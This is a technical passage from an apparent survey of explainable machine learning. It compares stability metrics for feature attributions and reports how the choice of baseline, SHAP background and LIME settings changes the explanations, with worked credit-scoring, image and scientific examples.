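The shares for runs A and B are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 3/4, 1 and 1. The persistence $p$ sets how slowly the weights decline, and Hwang and colleagues set it to $1 - 1/d$, which is 5/6 here. This gives a score of 0.83. The score would be 0.78 with a persistence of 0.5 and 0.88 with 0.9, so a stability score can itself depend on a setting. A score of 0.83 is also less impressive than it sounds, because both lists contain all six features and therefore always agree at full depth. Even a complete reversal of the order would score 0.51.

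Ties complicate every measure based on ranks. The four middle features all score 0.04 in both runs when their scores are rounded to two decimals. A program that orders tied features by their column in the data would produce the same list twice and report perfect agreement. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, show that this practice inflates similarity. One of their alternatives averages over all orders of the tied items. Each of the four features then has a one-half chance of being in each run's top three, so the expected overlap is $1 + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 2$ features out of three. Ties are common when LIME shows only a few features and sets the rest to zero.

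*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines **sign agreement** as the number of features that are in both top-k lists with the same sign, divided by $k$. A feature that drops out of the list counts as a disagreement, so the pair scores one third even though no feature in either top three changes sign. Reporting sign changes separately would be clearer. The only sign change here is for address, whose score is almost zero.

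**Kendall's W** summarizes any number of runs. For $m$ runs, let $R_i$ be the sum of feature $i$'s ranks and $\bar R$ the average of those sums:

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{m^2(d^3-d)}$$

A value of 1 means that every run gives the same ranking. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), which applies W to rankings of language models, describes 0 as essentially random. But random rankings don't average 0. As *GYROval* (2026) notes, they average $1/m$, which is 0.5 for two runs and 0.03 for thirty. The same paper gives a conversion to the average Spearman correlation between pairs of runs:

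$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

Fixed cutoffs for W are misleading because the average correlation they imply depends on the number of runs compared. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), a study of fraud detection, treats explanations with a W above 0.7 as stable enough for regulatory documentation. It used 30 subsamples, for which a W of 0.7 means an average correlation of 0.69. Runs A and B also pass this cutoff, with a W of 0.71, but their correlation is only 0.43.

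### Two indices for LIME

In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) measure the stability of LIME surrogates that use only a limited number of features. They run LIME several times (ten in their credit example) and check separately whether the runs select the same features and whether those features get similar coefficients.

The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. If each surrogate uses $s$ features and $F_a$ is the set that run $a$ selects, then

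$$\mathrm{VSI} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|F_a \cap F_b|}{s}$$

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) starts with a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient. For each feature, it finds the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, using only the runs that selected the feature. It then averages these shares over the features.

Suppose the top three scores in runs A and B were LIME coefficients with a standard error of 0.002. Recent accounts is the only feature in both top threes, so the VSI would be one third. Its two intervals overlap, so the CSI, which covers only features that can be compared, would be 1. The indices can differ this much, which is a good reason to report both, as Visani and colleagues recommend.

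A high CSI does not ensure that the coefficients are reliable, although the paper says it does. Noisier coefficients have wider intervals, so their intervals overlap just as often. Two 95% intervals of equal width fail to overlap only when the estimates are more than 3.92 standard errors apart, and the difference between two independent runs has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single run. Correct intervals therefore overlap in about 99.4% of pairs, whether each run uses 100 samples or 100,000.

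A low CSI means that the coefficients vary more across runs than expected from their intervals. This could be because runs select different features alongside a given feature, or because the intervals are too narrow. Visani and colleagues' variance formula makes them too narrow when the kernel is narrow, because it doesn't account for the loss of effective samples. In the earlier example with ten features and a kernel width of 0.75, only about 750 of the 5,000 samples are effective. If the surrogate's errors are similar across samples, the intervals are 39% as wide as they should be, and about 72% of pairs of intervals overlap. The CSI drops when LIME becomes noisy in this way, but the standard deviation of each coefficient across runs would measure the noise more directly.

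The VSI isn't limited to LIME. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) uses it, along with Jaccard overlap, for KernelSHAP.

### How far down a ranking is reliable

Conti and colleagues look for the longest top list whose order holds up across runs. They run the method 50 times on one input and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. The distance between two such distributions, $p_i$ and $p_j$, is

$$D(p_i, p_j) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p_i, p_j)}{\int \max(p_i, p_j)}$$

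The distance between two features is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the length of the longest top list in which every pair of features has a distance of at least 0.9. The 0.9 threshold is a choice, and a lower one gives longer lists.

For normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, the distance becomes

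$$D = \frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

A stability of 0.9 requires a gap of 2.67 standard deviations between the two features' scores. If the errors are independent, a single run puts the features in the wrong order about 3% of the time at that gap. The formula also shows why explanations with more features tend to be less stable. If the scores stay within the same range, adding features brings them closer together. Conti and colleagues confirmed this with synthetic scores.

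Suppose that run A's scores are the long-run averages for the refused applicant, and that each score has a standard deviation of 0.002 across runs. Recent accounts ranks far ahead of every other feature. The distance between income and debt ratio is only 0.33, so the explanation is 2-stable.

That result means that recent accounts reliably ranks above income. It does not mean that income belongs in second place, because the definition compares features only within the list. Any of the next three features could easily take income's position.

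A variant in the same paper fixes this by comparing every feature in a group with every feature outside it. For this applicant, a group of one passes, and a group of five passes because address is far behind the rest. Groups of two, three and four fail, so a lender could confidently list one reason or five, but not a number in between.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, ask instead whether the ranking matches the one that unlimited sampling would give. Their procedure tests whether the leading feature really has the highest score, then whether the second beats everything below it, and so on until a test fails. The chance of any error among the verified ranks is at most $\alpha$, which the user chooses. When the next feature down is the closest competitor, the test reduces to

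$$\frac{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_i^2 + \mathrm{SE}_j^2}} > z_{1-\alpha/2}$$

The right-hand side is 1.96 for an error rate of 5%. In run A, where the standard errors are 0.002, the ratio is about 20 for recent accounts against income and 0.35 for income against debt ratio, so the procedure verifies the first rank and stops.

Goldwasser and Hooker also estimate how many samples a pair would need:

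$$n' = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2\big(\tilde\sigma_i^2 + \tilde\sigma_j^2\big)$$

Here $\tilde\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of a single sample's contribution to feature $i$'s score. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples it. Verifying that income ranks above debt ratio would take about 31 times the original number of samples. A separate procedure checks whether the top $K$ features are the right set, regardless of order.

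This test and k-stability can disagree. Averaging 50 runs would reduce the standard errors to 0.00028 and raise the test's ratio for income versus debt ratio to 2.5, which is enough to verify their order. The distance between their distributions would still be 0.33, because that distance depends on how much single runs vary. A lender who publishes the average of many runs needs the test, while a lender who publishes a single run needs to know how much single runs vary.

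A program can't keep sampling until the ordinary test succeeds, because each repeat of the test increases the chance of a false result. Goldwasser and Hooker offer a stricter test that remains valid whenever sampling stops. For methods that estimate each feature separately, the program can instead discard the samples for an unclear pair of features and draw new ones.

The guarantee assumes independent, normally distributed scores with known variances. KernelSHAP's scores are not independent, because they all depend on the same coalitions. But when Goldwasser and Hooker explained 30 inputs from each of five datasets 50 times, the error rates for verified rankings stayed within the chosen limit, even for KernelSHAP.

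### When is a difference large?

A distance of 0.0053 or an overlap of 0.83 means little without something to compare it with. Researchers have compared such values with results from repeated runs and from random models. A third option is to compare them with the difference that would change the reader's decision.

**The noise floor** is the variation between runs when only the random draws change. Patel explained predictions for 120 people in census data, compared runs with different seeds, and called a change large if it exceeded 95% of those differences. For one normally distributed score, the corresponding threshold is $1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2}$, which *DecoyCount* (2026) uses to compare AI models that count objects in images. If the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.002, the threshold is 0.0055. The largest change between runs A and B is 0.003, so it is within the noise, even though it replaced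 two of the top three reasons.

Estimating the floor well takes several reruns. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), which measures web agents, warns that the gap between one pair of runs is a single random draw and can't serve as a limit. The floor can also change with a setting such as LIME's kernel width, so a user who compares two widths should measure the standard deviation at each and use $1.96\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$ as the floor.

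Seeds matter here too. Patel used the same seed before and after changing a setting, so much of the noise cancelled, but measured the floor with different seeds. A change below the floor could therefore still be real. It is just too small for someone comparing two ordinary runs to notice. If all the runs have independent seeds and similar noise, the effect of the setting can be separated out:

$$\text{effect}^2 = (\text{average squared distance between settings}) - (\text{average squared distance between reruns})$$

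If the root-mean-square distances are 0.005 and 0.003, for example, the setting accounts for 0.004.

The noise floor can show that a setting had an effect, but not whether the noise itself is acceptable. A very noisy method has a high floor, so the effect of almost any change of setting will fall below it. IG with fixed steps has a floor of zero, so even a trivial effect exceeds it.

**Random null models** provide a reference from outside the method. Hwang and colleagues use one for scores and another for rankings. The score model splits a total of 0.4 randomly among the features, using a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 1. A group of $r$ top features gets a share $\rho$ on average, and a larger $\kappa$ keeps the shares closer to their averages. Two random explanations with total $T$ then have an expected squared distance of

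$$\frac{2T^2(1-H)}{1+\kappa}, \qquad H = \frac{(1-\rho)^2}{d-r} + \frac{\rho^2}{r}$$

Here $H$ is the sum of the squares of the features' average shares, so it is larger when a few features dominate. Hwang and colleagues set $r$ to a third of the features, vary $\rho$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and $\kappa$ from 5 to 15, and use the smallest distance they get as the threshold. For six features, the threshold is 0.116. This is very lenient for the refused applicant, because run A's whole score vector has a length of only 0.129. Halving every score would produce a change well under the threshold. The total of 0.4 matches the average in Hwang and colleagues' data, but they don't adjust the total for each prediction.

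The ranking model is a Mallows model, which randomly reorders a shared central ranking. The probability of a ranking is proportional to $q^{s}$, where $s$ is the number of feature pairs ordered differently than in the central ranking. When $q = 0$, the ranking never changes, and as $q$ approaches 1, all rankings become equally likely. Hwang and colleagues set $q$ to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and again use the smallest average distance as the threshold.

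For top-three lists on Hwang and colleagues' German credit data, that threshold is 0.298. Replacing one feature gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5, so every change to the list exceeds the threshold. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the exceedance rate is then the share of pairs whose lists differ. An explanation can also exceed the threshold without varying more than the null model. At $q = 0.3$, two rankings from the null model have different top-three sets about 57% of the time. The highest rates that Hwang and colleagues report for random backgrounds, 24% to 49% depending on the dataset, are all lower.

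Hwang and colleagues offer a better comparison for individual applicants: the probability that five rankings from the null model would disagree at least as much as the five actual runs did. For the applicant whose two lists had nothing in common, this probability was 0.002, compared with a median of 0.68 in the same dataset, so that applicant's explanation was unusually unstable. However, they chose values of $q$ around 0.4 to match the variation they had observed. The model can therefore identify explanations that are less stable than usual, but it can't establish that the usual amount of variation is acceptable.

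A change in an explanation can be judged by whether it would alter **the reader's decision**, a threshold that doesn't depend on how noisy explanations usually are. Krishna and colleagues asked 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement between explanations. Twenty-one said a different set of top features, 19 a different sign, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order between features they cared about. Nearly all refused to compare the sizes of scores, because LIME and SHAP scores have different meanings. That objection doesn't apply to two runs of one method, where the sizes are comparable.

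When an explanation is used to make a specific decision, the natural measure of its stability is the probability that another run would change that decision. Suppose a bank reviews every factor that adds more than 0.04 to an applicant's risk. If run A's scores are the averages across runs and the standard deviation is 0.002, two runs would lead to different decisions about reviewing the credit score 43% of the time, and practically never about reviewing recent accounts. The same calculation works for a change of baseline or kernel width, so the effects of noise and settings can be compared on one scale.

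This requires knowing who will read the explanation and what they will do with it. Krishna and colleagues interviewed people at technology and financial companies, and a refused applicant may care about other things. Readers may also disagree about how to treat features with nearly equal scores. Some algorithms accept any feature whose score is within a set tolerance of the true top $K$, and with a tolerance of 0.003 the top three from either run would count as correct. Goldwasser and Hooker object that this lets in wrong features. An analyst who wants a rough idea of what drives the model could reasonably accept the tolerance, but an applicant might spend a year building up savings because a letter listed savings instead of income.

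## Experiments that change the reference

To measure how much a reference matters, researchers can change the reference, keep the model, input and method the same, and compare the scores. Completeness is a quick check that nothing else has changed, because the scores plus the model's output at the reference must add up to the same prediction every time. Hwang and colleagues checked this when they compared random samples of background rows with the full background. Some of their neural-network totals differed between separate runs, so they caution that those comparisons don't isolate the effect of the background.

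### Image classifiers

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee found little research on how the baseline affects IG when they published *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* in 2020. They compared references on Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. For 1,000 correctly classified images, they ranked the pixels by their scores under each reference, replaced the top-ranked pixels with average or blurred values, and recorded how quickly the network's output for the correct class fell. A faster fall means that the top-ranked pixels include more of those that support the class.

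Uniform noise and training images did better than most other references on this test. The blurred image did equally well when the replacement pixels were also blurred. Another test replaced a box around the centre of each attribution map. All the references did about equally well there, and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the picture. The paper reports its results as curves rather than numbers, and concludes that no reference was clearly the best.

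Every reference had a budget of 500 samples, so some of the differences could be estimation error. The noise and training images would have been at a disadvantage, because averages over many references need more samples to settle, but they still did well.

Choosing the baseline that gives the most convincing picture can mislead. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee show this with handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top-left corner reveals the correct label. Their network relied heavily on the corner, and expected gradients with training images as the reference correctly highlighted it. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced a more sensible-looking map of the digit.

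In 2021, Johannes Haug and colleagues extended these comparisons to tabular data, where people often used a baseline of all zeros. They found that the choice of baseline could substantially change how well attributions picked out features that distinguish the classes.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) replaces IG's straight line with a path that adds an image's broad structure before its fine detail. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet images with the ResNet18 network. They also included Guided IG, an earlier variant that at each step changes only the pixels with the smallest gradients.

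Their measure, DiffID, combines two tests. The insertion test adds pixels in order of importance and averages the network's confidence along the way, while the deletion test removes pixels in the same order. DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. In the paper's main results, for example, plain IG scored 0.256 on insertion and 0.097 on deletion, for a DiffID of 0.159. The baseline experiment gave these scores:

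| Method | Black | Average colour | Blurred | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Plain IG's score nearly doubles when the baseline changes from black to blurred. Kim and colleagues, who have an obvious interest in the result, present the table as evidence that their own method is robust to the choice of baseline. Their main experiments give plain IG a black baseline, which is standard practice, but of the three baselines black is the worst for plain IG and the best for Spectral IG. Spectral IG's lead over plain IG is 0.189 with the black baseline, 0.053 with the average colour, where Guided IG beats both, and only 0.010 with the blurred image.

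The baseline, rather than the path, may also explain most of Blur IG's advantage over plain IG. Blur IG is an older method whose path runs from a blurred image to a sharp one. It scored 0.312 in the main results, about twice as much as plain IG with a black baseline. But plain IG scored 0.304 when it also started from a blurred image.

Spectral IG's small DiffID range doesn't show that its attributions stay the same, because two maps can highlight different pixels and still get the same score. Showing that they are stable would require comparing the maps directly. DiffID also has its own reference, since removing a pixel means replacing it with something.

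### Scientific measurements

Zero baselines cause trouble in many scientific datasets, as they did in the blood sugar example.

In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in particle physics. They trained a network on about half a million simulated collisions to pick out events that produce a hypothetical heavy quark. Some of the network's inputs can never be zero, and for others, such as angles, zero describes a particular arrangement. They compared the IG scores from an all-zero baseline with the average scores from using 200 background events as baselines, 20 from each of the ten ordinary processes that can resemble the signal. A third version weighted the average by how often each process occurs.

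They averaged the scores of 5,000 signal events to rank the features, then retrained the network using only the top few. Rankings that used background events as the reference gave better accuracy and a better chance of detecting the new particle until the lists reached about 15 features. Weighting the processes helped slightly. The total momentum measured across the beam ranked first under every reference, but the zero baseline left out two features that they expected to matter, the lepton's momentum and the missing energy.

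This is good evidence for using background events to select features, but weaker evidence that attributions made with them explain the original network better. The retrained network learns from scratch, so features that separate signal from background can score well in the test even if the original network barely used them. Comparing signal events with background events is a natural way to find such features, so this reference has an advantage in the test.

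In contrast, Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, found that the baseline made little difference. Their network uses two-second recordings of brain activity from 19 electrodes to distinguish people with depression from healthy people. They had 140 participants and ran IG with 100 steps on 4,000 recordings. They describe two baselines, all zeros and random noise with the same mean and variance as the training data. The electrode rankings remained similar, as measured by a rank correlation and the Jaccard overlap of the top electrodes. They plot these results without giving the values. Their results section also describes one of the baselines as specific to each subject, so it isn't entirely clear which comparison the plot shows.

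If the comparison was between zeros and noise, there are good reasons to expect the results to agree. The preprocessing subtracts each channel's average, so zero represents an average signal rather than silence, and the noise is centred on the same value. Šarčević and Frid also take absolute values, so an electrode whose score changed from +0.1 to −0.1 would count as unchanged. They then average over time, recordings, participants and five trained networks. The agreement therefore supports the overall ranking of electrodes but is weak evidence about the explanation of one patient's recording.

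In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) use a network that takes the heart's electrical signal and identifies which of seven activities, from sitting to running, a person is doing. They reject the zero baseline because no heart produces a signal that is zero throughout. They use each person's sitting recording as the baseline instead, because cardiologists compare a recording with one taken at rest.

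If the heartbeats in the two recordings don't line up, the scores partly reflect the mismatch. Getnet and colleagues show two running segments that start at different points in the heartbeat and get inconsistent scores. To align the signals, they shift the baseline by up to one heartbeat. At each shift, they multiply the two signals moment by moment and add up the products. They keep the shift that gives the total with the largest absolute value.

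They justify the resting baseline on physiological grounds rather than by measuring how much its scores differ from those with a zero baseline. The choice probably affects their main finding, which is that the small waves before and after each heartbeat's main spike scored highest and the spike itself scored low. They explain this by saying that exercise changes the spike least. The alignment may also contribute. The spike is the tallest part of the signal and has the most influence on the total, so the best shift will tend to place one spike on top of the other, leaving little difference between them for IG to multiply. With a zero baseline, the spike would usually be the part furthest from the reference.

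Weather and climate models allow even more choices of reference. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos. They used only the system's average state as the reference for IG and SHAP, but note that another forecast or a seasonal average could also be appropriate.

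One of the Lorenz equations shows how much could depend on this. The variable $z$ changes at the rate $xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$, which equals −8 at the state (8, 8, 27). Applying IG to this formula gives:

| Baseline | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin, (0, 0, 0) | 32 | 32 | −72 | −8 |
| Average state, about (0, 0, 23.5) | 32 | 32 | −9.3 | 54.7 |
| Mirror image, (−8, −8, 27) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

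The score for $z$ is by far the largest of the three when the baseline is the origin, and the smallest when it is the average state. The mirror-image state has the same rate of change as the explained state, so with that baseline there is no difference to explain, and all three scores are zero.

Higgs and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues, who did vary the baseline. Their network predicts the average global temperature from a map of the year's temperatures. They explained its prediction for 2022 in three ways:

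| Baseline | What the scores explain | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | Why the prediction is 15.4°C rather than 0°C | Broad contributions from the tropics and subtropics |
| Average for 1850–1880 | Why 2022 is warmer than the pre-industrial period | Land and mid-latitude oceans stand out |
| The year 2025 | Why 2022 is 0.3°C cooler than 2025 | All the scores are small |

IG and a version of SHAP gave almost identical results when they used the same baseline. In this experiment, changing the baseline affected the results far more than switching between the two methods.

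### Loan applicants

With SHAP, the equivalent experiment changes the people in the background. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) did this with simulated credit records in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. They grouped the features into six blocks, including late payments and revolving credit (credit cards and similar borrowing), and trained a model made of decision trees. The simulated lender turned down the riskiest 20% of applicants.

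The simulation's five repetitions each include explanations of 400 refusals. Each explanation compares the refused applicant with 50 people who narrowly passed. One version draws the 50 at random from everyone who narrowly passed, and the other picks those most similar to the applicant, judged by how often the model's trees sort both people into the same final group. With only six blocks, the program can evaluate all 64 coalitions for every reference person, so neither version has error from sampling coalitions.

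Switching from random to similar reference people changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants, and the median Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.67. Sudjianto and Burakov also kept the reference people the same and replaced the fitted model with the true risk formula, which they know because they wrote the simulation. This changed the leading reason for only about 7%. Some of the 32% could be sampling error, since a second random draw of 50 people would also change a few leading reasons. The simulation was also designed to have strong interactions, so the share could be quite different at a real lender.

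*RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect, but the choice it compares is between the training data and the full dataset. These are samples of much the same population, so the scores they produce should be similar. The paper accepts that heavily skewed or deliberately manipulated reference data can substantially distort SHAP. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found ordinary SHAP highly sensitive to the number of reference rows, but this is largely due to sampling error.

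The direction of the change in the credit experiment is easiest to see in one applicant, whom Sudjianto and Burakov chose because the change was especially large. This person has an account more than 90 days overdue and is using 53% of their available revolving credit. Positive scores raise the estimated risk, measured in log odds:

| Block | Random people who passed | Similar people who passed |
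|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Instalment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public records | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The totals are almost equal, but the main reason changes from late payments to revolving credit. Only 54% of the random group had ever paid late, and its members used, on average, the same share of their credit as the applicant. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, but they used only 27% of their credit. Comparing the applicant with people who have the same payment problems makes those problems count for less, just as a feature that matches an IG baseline gets an attribution of zero.

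The score for the age of the credit history looks strange, because the applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old and still counts against them in the first column. This comes from an interaction that the researchers built into the simulation. Let $\tau$ be close to 1 for a history shorter than about four years and close to 0 for a longer one, and let $u$ be the share of revolving credit in use. The true log odds contain the terms $0.6\tau - 3.4\tau u$, so at high levels of borrowing a short history lowers the risk. Compared with a reference person $r$, the exact score for the age of the history is

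$$(\tau_x - \tau_r)\Big(0.6 - 3.4\,\frac{u_x + u_r}{2}\Big)$$

The applicant has a long history ($\tau_x = 0$) and credit use of $u_x = 0.53$. Compared with someone who has a short history and the same credit use, the applicant's score is −1 × (0.6 − 1.80) = 1.20. Compared with someone who also has a long history, it is zero. The average score is 0.46 for the random group and 0.005 for the similar group.

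The last two figures use the true risk formula, so they contain no error from the fitted model, and each is correct for its own comparison group. The lender has to decide whether to compare this applicant with everyone who narrowly passed, or only with those who passed despite similar payment problems.

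## Experiments that change LIME's and other perturbation settings

Many attribution methods alter an image and record how the model's output changes. The user may have to choose how many altered copies to make, how much of the image to mask, and how strongly to blur it or add noise. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) was the first systematic study of these choices.

### One setting at a time

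They explained predictions for 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four image classifiers all label correctly. Two were the standard GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two were robust versions of the same networks, trained to resist small adversarial changes to the pixels. This training reduced their accuracy on ImageNet's validation images to 51% and 56%, compared with 69% and 76% for the standard versions.

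The study covers seven methods, including IG and LIME. Two others, the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input, have no settings. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. Sliding Patch moves a blank square across the image and records how far the model's output falls at each position. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest area of the image that, when blurred, removes the prediction. For images, LIME first groups neighbouring pixels into regions called superpixels, then masks a random selection of them in each sample.

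Bansal and colleagues changed one setting at a time and compared each new map with the map from a reference setting. The table gives the average structural similarity, an image-comparison score that equals 1 for identical maps.

| Setting changed | GoogLeNet | Robust GoogLeNet | ResNet | Robust ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: 50 copies to 100–800 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Sliding Patch: 29 pixels to 5–53 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
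| Sliding Patch: 53 pixels to 52 or 54 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Changing LIME's random seed altered its maps for ResNet more than a large change in patch size altered Sliding Patch's. This comparison between methods is rough, because the similarity score also depends on what each method's maps look like. LIME looked much more stable under a different score, which compares the outlines in two maps. Bansal and colleagues put this down to the superpixel boundaries, which stay in the same place whatever attributions the superpixels receive.

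Doubling LIME's sample count from 500 to 1,000 also changed the maps, so 500 samples were too few for these images.

Patch size changes the target quantity, and no single size suits two pictures that show a tennis ball at different sizes on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels produced a blank map because the network still recognized the ball with a piece missing. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch. A patch of width $p$ overlaps an object of width $w$ at $w + p - 1$ positions in each direction, so a 53-pixel patch can highlight an area 71 pixels wide around the smaller ball.

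With Meaningful Perturbation, it is hard to know when to stop searching. For a photograph of a studio couch, the ordinary ResNet's map was noisy after 289, 309 and 319 steps, stable after 379 and 409, and noisy again after 449. The usual limit is 300 steps. The robust ResNet's map settled within about ten steps. More blur scattered the ordinary ResNet's maps but smoothed the robust one's.

### Individual images and dataset averages

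Two different maps could still be equally accurate, so Bansal and colleagues also scored each map with the insertion and deletion tests and by how well it located the main object. The location scores were especially unstable, and some of that instability comes from the accuracy test itself. When the patch size changed by one pixel, the maps for the two ordinary networks barely changed, but the location error for a typical image had a standard deviation of about a quarter of its mean.

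Researchers usually report accuracy averaged over a whole dataset, which hides most of the effect of a random seed. With a new LIME seed, the insertion score of a single image typically varied by about 0.04. If the changes are independent across images, the average over 1,735 images varies by only $0.04/\sqrt{1735}$, or about 0.001. So a method's average score can be steady even when the explanation each user gets depends on the seed.

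Other settings did change the average scores. Bansal and colleagues write in their introduction that some settings cause up to ten times more variation in accuracy than others, but their detailed results show much larger ratios. In LIME, changing the number of superpixels affected the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. In Meaningful Perturbation, changing the blur radius affected it 16.6 times as much as changing the seed, and changing the number of steps affected it 74 times as much.

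These ratios would probably be far smaller for a single image. Averaging across images nearly eliminates the effect of the seed, but it preserves effects that shift the results for most images in the same direction, as changing the number of superpixels can.

Accuracy scores varied 2.4 times less for the robust networks than for the ordinary ones. The advantage was clearest for SmoothGrad and Meaningful Perturbation. For LIME it depended on the similarity measure, and when the patch size changed a lot, the robust ResNet's maps were less steady than the ordinary one's. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the robust networks learned to resist small changes to pixels, which doesn't help when a method masks a whole region. A lender or hospital can't switch to a robust network just to get steadier explanations, because that would replace the model it wants to explain with a less accurate one.

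Smoothing can also make a map steadier while hiding what is particular to the model. As SmoothGrad averaged over more copies, the ordinary ResNet's maps became up to 1.4 times as similar to the robust ResNet's plain gradients, although the networks are quite different. Someone comparing the maps could wrongly conclude that the two networks use the same evidence.

### Halving the kernel width

Amoukou and Brunel ran LIME on the German credit data, a tabular dataset, with two kernel widths, and 20% of its coefficients changed sign between them. The data describes 1,000 borrowers with 20 features. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 80% of the borrowers and explained its predictions for the rest. One kernel width was the median distance between two borrowers, and the other was half that.

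It's hard to tell how many of the sign changes came from the width, because Amoukou and Brunel don't compare them with repeated runs at a single width. Sampling noise alone can change the sign of a coefficient close to zero. Their other measure, the change in a coefficient relative to its original size, also gives very large values when the original is close to zero.

The formula for tabular LIME suggests that noise could explain much of the result. For 20 independent, normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1, the median distance is about 6.2. With four bins per feature, halving a kernel width set to that distance raises the probability that another feature stays in the applicant's bin from 25.2% to 26.0%. Such a small change should hardly affect the target quantity.

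The width would matter much more if Amoukou and Brunel switched off the bins, because LIME would then use the actual distances. The weight of a sample at the median distance would fall from 0.61 to 0.14.

### Samples that carry almost no weight

A narrow kernel can make image explanations very noisy. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, explained 100 ImageNet images with ten random seeds each and compared the 20 highest-scoring superpixels. At a kernel width of 0.25, the average Jaccard similarity between seeds was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples.

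They trace this to the weights. In their formula, a sample with $m$ masked superpixels has the weight

$$\pi = e^{-m/\sigma^2}$$

At a width of 0.25, masking one superpixel reduces the weight to $e^{-16}$, or about one ten-millionth. For an image with 20 superpixels, a typical sample masks ten and has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Only about two samples in 100,000 mask fewer than two superpixels. The ridge penalty therefore dominates the fit and pushes the scores towards zero, as it does in tabular LIME with a very narrow kernel. The remaining differences between superpixels depend mostly on the few samples with the least masking.

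Removing the weights made LIME much more stable at narrow widths. Removing the penalty instead helped only a little, because without it the regression had too little usable data to determine the scores. At a width of 5, most samples had substantial weight, and neither change made much difference.

This diagnosis depends on how LIME measures distance. Tan and colleagues chose Euclidean distance, which Ribeiro and colleagues recommended for images. The library's image explainer uses cosine distance by default, which equals $1 - \sqrt{k/d}$ when a sample keeps $k$ of $d$ superpixels. That distance never exceeds 1, so a width of 0.25 is much less restrictive. The table compares the weight of a sample that changes ten of 20 features:

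| Version of LIME | Kernel width | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Images, Euclidean distance, as in *GLIME* | 0.25 | about $10^{-70}$ |
| Images, cosine distance, library default | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Tabular data, library default | 3.35 | 0.64 |

At its default kernel width, tabular LIME gives close samples barely more weight than distant ones, so its variation between runs is ordinary sampling error and not the result of samples with almost no weight.

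Tan and colleagues' remedy, GLIME-Binomial, builds the weights into the sampling. It keeps each superpixel with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and gives every sample the same weight. With unlimited samples it produces the same scores as LIME, so it changes only the estimation error.

The same idea would help tabular LIME at moderately narrow widths. In the earlier example with ten features, four bins and a width of 0.5, LIME's 5,000 weighted samples gave only as much information as two or three equally weighted ones. A program could instead draw each feature from the applicant's bin 71% of the time and weight all 5,000 samples equally. The standard error would then be about 3% of the surrogate's typical error, and the ridge penalty would shrink each score by about 0.1% instead of 97%.

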